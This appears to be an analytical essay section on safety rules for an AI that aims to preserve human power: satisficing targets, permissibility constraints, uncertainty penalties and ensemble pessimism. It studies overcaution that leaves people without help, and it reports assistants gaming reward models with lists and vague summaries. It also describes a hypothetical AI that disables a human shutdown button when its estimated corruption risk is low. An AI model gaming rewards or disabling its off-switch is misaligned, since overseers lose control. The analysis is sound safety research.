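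The agent first calculates the highest and lowest expected total it could get after each action. It then picks one action aimed at or below the target and another aimed at or above it, and randomizes between them so that the expected total equals the target. After each step it rescales the target to fit the new situation. In SatisfIA's example, an agent at a market can buy one or two packs of three apples. If the target is five apples, it can buy two packs with probability 2/3 and one pack with probability 1/3.

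The average alone is a poor goal. SatisfIA describes an agent meant to return the Earth's temperature to its pre-industrial level, which it does on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. But many policies usually reach the target, so the designers can add safety criteria for choosing among them. In the running example, suppose the target is a gain of 1.5 bits. The AI can repair the car with probability 75% or reorganize transport with probability 50%, doing nothing otherwise in either case. It estimates both policies at 1.5 bits, but their true averages are 1.2 bits for the car and 0.15 for transport. One of SatisfIA's suggestions is to prefer results that vary little, which would favor the car here.

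SatisfIA proves that the agent hits its target whenever the target is feasible and the world model predicts correctly. When the model makes mistakes, the agent is subject to a version of the optimizer's curse sometimes called the satisficer's curse. An option accepted because its estimate clears a threshold tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If true effects and errors each have a standard deviation of one bit and the agent accepts the first action with an estimate above 2 bits, it expects 2.6 bits on average and gets 1.3. Only 18% of the actions it accepts are worth 2 bits or more. Aiming for exactly 2 bits doesn't solve the problem, because actions with that estimate are worth 1 bit on average.

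Still, unlike maximization, a target limits the damage. The average disappointment from aiming at 2 bits is 1 bit whether the AI considers ten actions or a million. A modest target also keeps the AI among actions it understands. In the earlier example of a million plans that change nothing, 1,000 unusual plans had errors of 3 bits and the rest had errors of half a bit. If the AI picks at random among the plans with estimates close to 1 bit, it picks an unusual one about 0.1% of the time. With a target of 2 bits, it picks an unusual one 28% of the time, and with 3 bits, it nearly always does.

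Setting the target is therefore the hard part. If the designers tell the AI to aim halfway to the best feasible result, they rely on its highest estimate, which error inflates most. Among 1,000 actions with the same one-bit errors, the top estimate is about 4.6 bits, so the AI would aim for 2.3 and get 1.15. A low fixed target avoids this, but an AI that has found a safe way to give people 2 bits of power will sometimes do nothing, just to bring the average down to its target of 1.

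### Forbidding a fall in human power

Heitzig and Potham describe a third kind of limit in the appendix to their 2026 paper. Instead of seeking high values of L, the AI could serve the person it works for, perhaps through an assistance game, as long as it takes only permissible actions. With ρ = 1, an action is permissible if

E[2^(−L(next state))] ≤ 2^(−ηP)/(1 − γᵣ).

The left side is the disempowerment the AI expects after the action. The right side is the total disempowerment if P stayed at its present level forever, which is 100 times the present amount when γᵣ is 0.99. So the AI must not let human power fall in the long run.

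Heitzig and Potham warn that such constraints may be impossible to satisfy. If a drought will reduce people's power by at least half a bit whatever the AI does, no action is permissible, not even the one that limits the loss to half a bit. If power is about to grow by one bit without the AI's help, the rule lets the AI prevent that growth. Comparing outcomes with what would happen if the AI did nothing would avoid both problems, but it would add another prediction that could be wrong.

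The two sides of the formula also cover different numbers of steps when the world model is finite, as it is in their theory. The right side adds up disempowerment forever, while the left side stops when the model ends. With ten steps left, γᵣ = 0.99 and η = 1, an action would still be permissible if P fell by almost 3.4 bits at once and stayed at that level to the end. The designers could fix this by adding up both sides over the same number of steps.

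The rule removes the direct incentive to overestimate power, since an action gains nothing from an estimate far above the threshold. But the AI still uses its own estimates to check whether an action meets the threshold. In the running example, all three actions pass because the AI expects none of them to reduce power. But with the prior from the shrinkage example, reorganizing transport has a 38% chance of reducing it, compared with about 0.02% for repairing the car. If the AI's employer prefers the transport plan, the rule allows it.

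Near the threshold, the satisficer's curse applies again. Suppose an employer would profit from any of ten plans, each of which would reduce human power by one bit. If the AI's estimates have independent, normal errors with a standard deviation of one bit, each plan has a 16% chance of appearing harmless, and the chance that at least one does is 82%. An AI that can revise a rejected plan and submit it to the same test will be even more likely to let a harmful plan through, because it can keep revising until an error makes the plan appear harmless. The rule is much better at stopping large harms, since a plan that would reduce power by four bits passes only about once in 30,000 times.

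The designers could add a safety margin by permitting an action only if the AI expects it to raise power by at least one bit. In the example with ten harmful plans, this lowers the chance that at least one passes from 82% to 21%. But the rule would usually forbid doing nothing too, unless the designers made an exception for it. And a margin that suits familiar plans is too small for novel ones, where the AI's errors are larger. With errors of 3 bits, the chance that at least one of the ten harmful plans passes is still 95%.

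## Penalizing uncertainty about an action's effects

Unlike a fixed safety margin, an uncertainty penalty grows with the error in the AI's estimate of an action. The AI scores an action by

estimate − k × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate and k sets how cautious the AI is.

In the running example, repairing the car (A) scores 2 − 0.5k, reorganizing transport (B) scores 3 − 3k and doing nothing (C) scores 0. A scores higher than B when k is above 0.4. B scores below C when k is above 1, and A does when k is above 4. So for any k between 0.4 and 4, the AI repairs the car, as it would with shrinkage, but without needing a prior over effects on power.

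### What the penalty guarantees

Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than k standard deviations. The true value of the chosen action is then at least its penalized score, which is at least zero, the score of doing nothing. So the AI never leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. It can still miss a better action, but that action's true value is at most 2kσ higher than the chosen one's, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in the AI's estimate for the missed action. So the AI can miss a much better action only if it was very unsure about that action.

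*MOPO* (2020) proves a similar result for offline learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of data and can't try anything out. With a penalty for the model's uncertainty, the program's policy does about as well as any policy that stays in situations the model predicts accurately.

The condition on the errors gets harder to meet as the list of actions grows. With 1,000 independent normal errors and k = 3, the AI has a 74% chance of overestimating at least one action by more than the penalty. In the earlier example, where all million plans are worthless and 1,000 of them have much noisier estimates, k has to reach about 3 before the AI usually picks one of the ordinary plans.

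Shrinkage multiplies an estimate, while the penalty subtracts from it, and the difference matters most for very high estimates. If B's estimate were 8 bits, shrinkage would cut it to 0.8 bits and the AI would still choose A. Under the penalty with k = 1, B would score 5, well above A, and the AI would choose B. Shrinkage towards zero also never makes a positive estimate negative, whereas a large enough penalty makes every uncertain action look harmful.

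### The lowest estimate and the worst case

An AI often has no direct measure of its error, so developers train several models, called an ensemble, and use the spread of their estimates instead. Suppose ten world models evaluate the running example. Eight predict that B will work and add 4.5 bits, and two predict that it will fail and subtract 3 bits. For A, eight predict a gain of 2.25 bits and two predict a gain of 1 bit. The averages and standard deviations are the same as before.

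| Rule | Score of A (bits) | Score of B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the models | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Soft worst case (ρ = 1) | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| Lowest estimate | 1.0 | −3.0 |

Using the lowest estimate avoids having to choose k, but the size of the penalty then depends on the number of models. If the models' errors are independent and normal, the lowest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below. An AI that adds models to its ensemble therefore becomes more cautious, even if it has learned nothing new about the action.

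It also matters whether the AI takes the lowest estimate for a whole plan or at every step. Suppose one model predicts that a plan's first step gains 1 bit and its second loses 1, and another model predicts the reverse. Both predict no change overall, but an AI that takes the lower estimate at each step estimates a total loss of 2 bits, which neither model predicts.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are closely related. In bits, their formula is

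score = −(1/ρ) × log₂ E[2^(−ρx)],

where x is the gain a model predicts and E averages over the models. When ρ is close to zero, the score is the plain average. As ρ grows, it approaches the lowest estimate. If the predictions are normally distributed, it equals the average minus 0.35 × ρ × σ², which is a penalty on the variance.

Hahami and colleagues derive the formula by imagining an adversary who shifts weight to the pessimistic models but is penalized for departing from the AI's own weights. At ρ = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the two models that are pessimistic about B from 20% to 98%. For A, where less is at stake, the pessimistic models' weight rises only to 37%. The variance version can penalize too heavily when predictions aren't normally distributed. At ρ = 3, it would score B at −6.4 bits, although no model predicts a loss of more than 3 bits.

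### Caution and paralysis

At k = 4, the AI is indifferent between repairing the car and doing nothing. If gains and losses of every size were equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the repair reduces the person's power would be only about 1 in 30,000, so an AI that refused to make the repair would be too cautious.

The downside of too much caution becomes clear over many decisions. The table uses the repeated choice from the shrinkage example, where the options are an action as noisy as A, an action as noisy as B, and doing nothing.

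| k | How often the AI does nothing | Average true gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.07 |

Shrinkage achieves 0.43 bits here. Even with a well-chosen k, the penalty improves only slightly on plain maximization, because it also discourages actions worth taking. The argument for using it applies when the AI has no usable prior, or when a loss is much worse than a missed gain.

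*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of paralysis. A program has 100 pulls to divide between two levers. Its data show that the first lever pays out half the time but include nothing about the second. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the program always pulls the first lever, even when the second pays far more. A program without the penalty, trained on many guesses about the second lever, tries that lever briefly and then keeps pulling whichever is better. It loses a little when the second lever is worse.

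Trying an unknown lever takes one pull, but rebuilding a town's transport could take people years, and they may not be able to undo it. The example therefore supports testing an uncertain action only where the test takes little time and effort or can be reversed.

Part of the paralysis comes from treating inaction as harmless and certain. The running example measures every action against doing nothing, so C scores zero with no error. But suppose the local bus company is about to close. Compared with today, doing nothing would then reduce the person's power by 2 bits, with an error of 1 bit. Repairing the car would keep their power at today's level, with an error of about 1.1 bits if the two errors are independent. Scored this way, doing nothing beats the repair only when k exceeds about 17, compared with 4 before.

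The long-term aggregate L includes the harm from inaction, since it adds up disempowerment at every future moment, whatever caused it. Penalizing only departures from inaction would partly undo this. People who already have little power would suffer most, because they have the most to gain from help and an AI may know the least about them.

### Known risks and a wrong model

Heitzig and Potham's formulas already contain two kinds of risk aversion. The exponent ζ makes unreliable goals count for less, and ρ lowers L when future power is uncertain. Both respond only to risks that the world model contains. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes irreducible chance in the environment from what a model doesn't know because its data are limited. Penalties like the one in *MOPO* target this lack of knowledge.

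ζ is therefore ineffective when the world model overestimates people's chances of success. In the earlier example of goals that take ten steps, a larger ζ even increased the overestimate.

The parameter ρ has the same limit. If the AI has only one world model, and that model assigns probability 1 to the new transport system adding 4.5 bits, the score is 4.5 at every value of ρ.

But L contains an average over possible futures, and the AI could include several world models in that average too. With one person, one future moment, and η and ξ both equal to 1, L divided by ρ equals the formula of Hahami and colleagues. If ρ is also 1, B scores −0.7, as in the table of rules, and the AI chooses A. It would choose A whenever the pessimistic models had more than 2.8% of the weight. An AI that took the plain average of the predicted gains would prefer B until those models' weight reached a third.

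The AI has to average over its world models at the right step of the calculation. Suppose a person has 16 possible goals, one of which the present state already satisfies. In one world model, the person can attain the other 15 for certain, and in an equally plausible one, they can attain none of them. The person's power is therefore either 4 bits or 0. Averaging inside L gives 0.91 bits. If the AI instead averages each capability C first, every uncertain goal gets a capability of 0.5, and the formula for individual power gives 2.25 bits. That is more than the plain average of the two power values, 2 bits, so ζ offers no protection when the AI averages at this step. The formula treats each goal separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that all 15 would fail together.

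Each imagined future also has to follow one model from beginning to end. Suppose one model predicts that a plan adds 1 bit at each of ten steps, and another predicts that it removes 1 bit at each. At ρ = 1, the person's final power scores −9 bits if each future sticks to one model. If the AI draws a new model at every step, the score is only −3.2 bits, because this treats a lasting mistake as bad luck that partly evens out. Ni and colleagues keep one model fixed throughout each imagined future for a related reason, to account for the uncertainty about which model is true.

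No value of ρ helps with a possibility that every model leaves out, because the imagined adversary can only give more weight to pessimistic models that are already included.

### Evidence from robots and language models

Offline learning is the closest match to an AI that plans with a learned world model. After *MOPO*, penalties for model uncertainty became common, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used one to train policies for real robots.

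To test how much penalty is useful, Ni and colleagues trained 100 world models on recorded data and varied only the strength of the penalty. On 12 simulated walking and running tasks, the average score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with a mild one and 57.4 with the strongest. The effect varied widely between tasks. In one task, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, while on a set of mazes even the mildest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

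The results don't show that caution is unnecessary. The best cautious method from earlier work still averaged 83.6 on the 12 tasks. Even without a penalty, Ni and colleagues used the models' disagreement to cut off imagined futures once they became unreliable. They also tuned two settings for each data set by performance in the true environment, as is common practice. An AI that estimates human power has no such environment to tune in, and the right k evidently varies widely between tasks.

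The other main evidence concerns reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They flipped a quarter of the training labels and treated a much larger reward model's scores as the true reward. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles achieved a true reward up to about 75% higher than single models did on average. As selection got stronger, the true reward eventually fell when the system used the average of the five scores, but not when it used the lowest score or penalized variance among the scores.

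In reinforcement learning, the same two rules reduced the problem but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered performance.

Later tests give less reason to prefer pessimistic rules to a plain average. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that the average was usually best or nearly best, and that taking the lowest score was worse overall. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had five AI judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. The plain average picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the lowest score and the penalized score for 13 each, and the best single judge for 9. The differences between the ensemble rules could easily be due to chance. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the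 time, so the test could have missed a real advantage.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adds a pessimistic rule to a method that trains language models directly on preference data. The rule uses the lowest of several models' rewards.

### When all the models make the same mistake

A penalty based on disagreement fails when the models are wrong together. If J models have errors with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of r between every pair, Afrin and Shihab's formulas give

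variance of the average's error = σ² × [1/J + r(J − 1)/J]
expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − r)(J − 1)/J.

As r rises, the error of the average grows while the disagreement between the models shrinks. With ten models and r = 0.9, the average has an error of 0.95σ, but the models' estimates differ by only about 0.3σ. An AI that uses this spread to estimate its error will overestimate its accuracy by a factor of about three.

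Correlated errors can defeat the penalty in the running example. Suppose the ten models learned about car repairs from separate records, so their errors about A are independent. But they all learned about new transport systems from the same few cases, so their errors about B have a correlation of 0.99. The estimates of A then typically differ by 0.47 bits and those of B by 0.28 bits. B now appears both better and safer than A, and raising k only increases its lead.

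Eisenstein and colleagues observed the effect of shared errors in ensembles of reward models. They trained language models from scratch with five different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. Ensembles whose members came from different initial training runs were the most diverse and worked best. On a summarization task, using these ensembles led to a better summary than the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their initial training and 85.3% for single reward models.

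Yet the researchers identified five ways of gaming the score that even the diverse ensembles rewarded. One assistant learned to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the training data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, but became shorter and dropped numbers when the goal was factual accuracy, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models agreed when they scored text far from their training data because they extended the same patterns in the same way, so their agreement there did not show that the scores were accurate.

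Adding more models doesn't stop the gaming if the models share errors. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, as an ensemble grows, optimizing it leads to the same result as optimizing the true reward if the models' errors are unbiased. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, however, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. For human power, the most worrying shared error is that all the world models omit the same group of people, because the models will agree perfectly about an action that harms that group.

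Penalizing uncertainty may even concentrate a search on errors that all the models share. The penalty rules out plans for which the models' estimates differ, so the plans left at the top are either good or overestimated by every model in the same way.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the AI can't detect such errors from its models alone, so it needs outside evidence. If an action's true value were one bit lower and every model overrated it by one bit more, all the estimates would stay the same, and so would anything the AI could calculate from them.

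That evidence contains errors too, and with a single outside measure, they look the same as errors that all the models share. Two outside measures with unrelated errors solve this problem, because only the models' own errors appear in both comparisons. For human power, these might be records of which goals people attained and people's own reports of what they can do. But good measures are hard to find. Two AI judges that Afrin and Shihab held back for this purpose had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests. With 80 pairs of answers, their method gave no useful limit on the error, and they estimate that it would need around 100,000 pairs.

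### Finding out more before acting

An uncertainty penalty can give the AI a reason to learn. Suppose a trial on one bus route would cut the error for B from 3 bits to 1 bit. At k = 1, B scores zero before the trial. If the estimate for B is still 3 bits afterwards, B scores 2, which is higher than A's score. If the estimate has fallen to 1 bit, B still scores zero and the AI repairs the car.

But the penalty alone won't make the AI run the trial. Testing one route for one month changes hardly anyone's power, so an AI that scores only an action's direct effects would assign it almost no benefit. When planning, the AI has to consider what it would learn from the trial and how it would then choose, as the program with the two levers does.

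Asking people is often the test with the smallest downside. In the confirmation example, an AI that wrongly put the rate of mistakes at 1% slightly preferred to obey at once, because it had no doubt about its world model. If the AI also considers a model with the true rate of 10% and averages the person's capability over both, it prefers to ask once the second model has a weight of 0.7%. Asking reduces the person's capability very little if the first model is right and increases it a lot if the second is.

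People can also supply evidence that an ensemble lacks. A passenger may know that the last bus leaves before the hospital's evening shift ends, a fact missing from all of the AI's models. But if the AI asks thousands of people about a reform none of them has experienced, their answers may all be wrong in the same way, just as the models' predictions can be.

The penalty also has the unwelcome effect of rewarding an AI for making people's lives more predictable, since that reduces its uncertainty. Suppose a fixed shuttle to a few places would add 1.6 bits, with an error of only 0.05. At k = 1 it scores 1.55, slightly more than the repaired car. The car would probably give the person more power, but its effects are harder to forecast.

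### Planning for the AI's own failure

Heitzig and Potham guard against dependence on the AI by being pessimistic about one part of the world model, its forecast of the AI's own behavior. The designers wrap the learned model in a second model that adds ways for the AI to fail.

In the first version, the AI breaks down at some rate per step, temporarily or permanently, and then does nothing. In the earlier example, the AI chooses between helping a person with eight goals for 20 steps and teaching them to attain four alone. It switches to teaching once the assumed breakdown rate exceeds 1.7% per step. Heitzig and Potham require only that the rate be above 1 − γᵣ, which is 1% when γᵣ is 0.99. A rate of 1.1% meets this requirement, but the AI would still choose to make the person dependent.

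The second version adds a small chance that the AI becomes permanently corrupt and tries to minimize human power. Heitzig and Potham calculate this by reversing the sign of P while the AI is corrupt, and the sign of L when the calculation passes between a healthy and a corrupt state. The method works only with ρ = 1, because otherwise L can't be calculated step by step.

Followed literally, this recipe makes corruption look too harmless. L adds up disempowerment over time, so with γᵣ = 0.99, η = 1 and constant power, a healthy AI's future has an L of P − 6.6. With the two reversals, a corrupt AI's future has an L of P + 6.6. The AI would therefore count corruption as a loss only if it lowered people's power by more than 13.3 bits. If only ten steps remained instead of infinitely many, the threshold would still be 6.5 bits. The designers could avoid this by reversing the sign only when predicting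 how a corrupt AI would act, then scoring the resulting future with the ordinary formula.

With that repair, the hedge could change how the AI treats a button that destroys it. Suppose a person has 4 bits of power with a healthy AI, 2 bits without any AI and none with a corrupt one. If the button works, the person will always destroy a corrupt AI but has a 10% chance of destroying a healthy one by mistake. An AI that counts only the final outcome should leave the button working if its chance of becoming corrupt is above 2.4%. If its designers had put that chance at 1%, it would disable the button.
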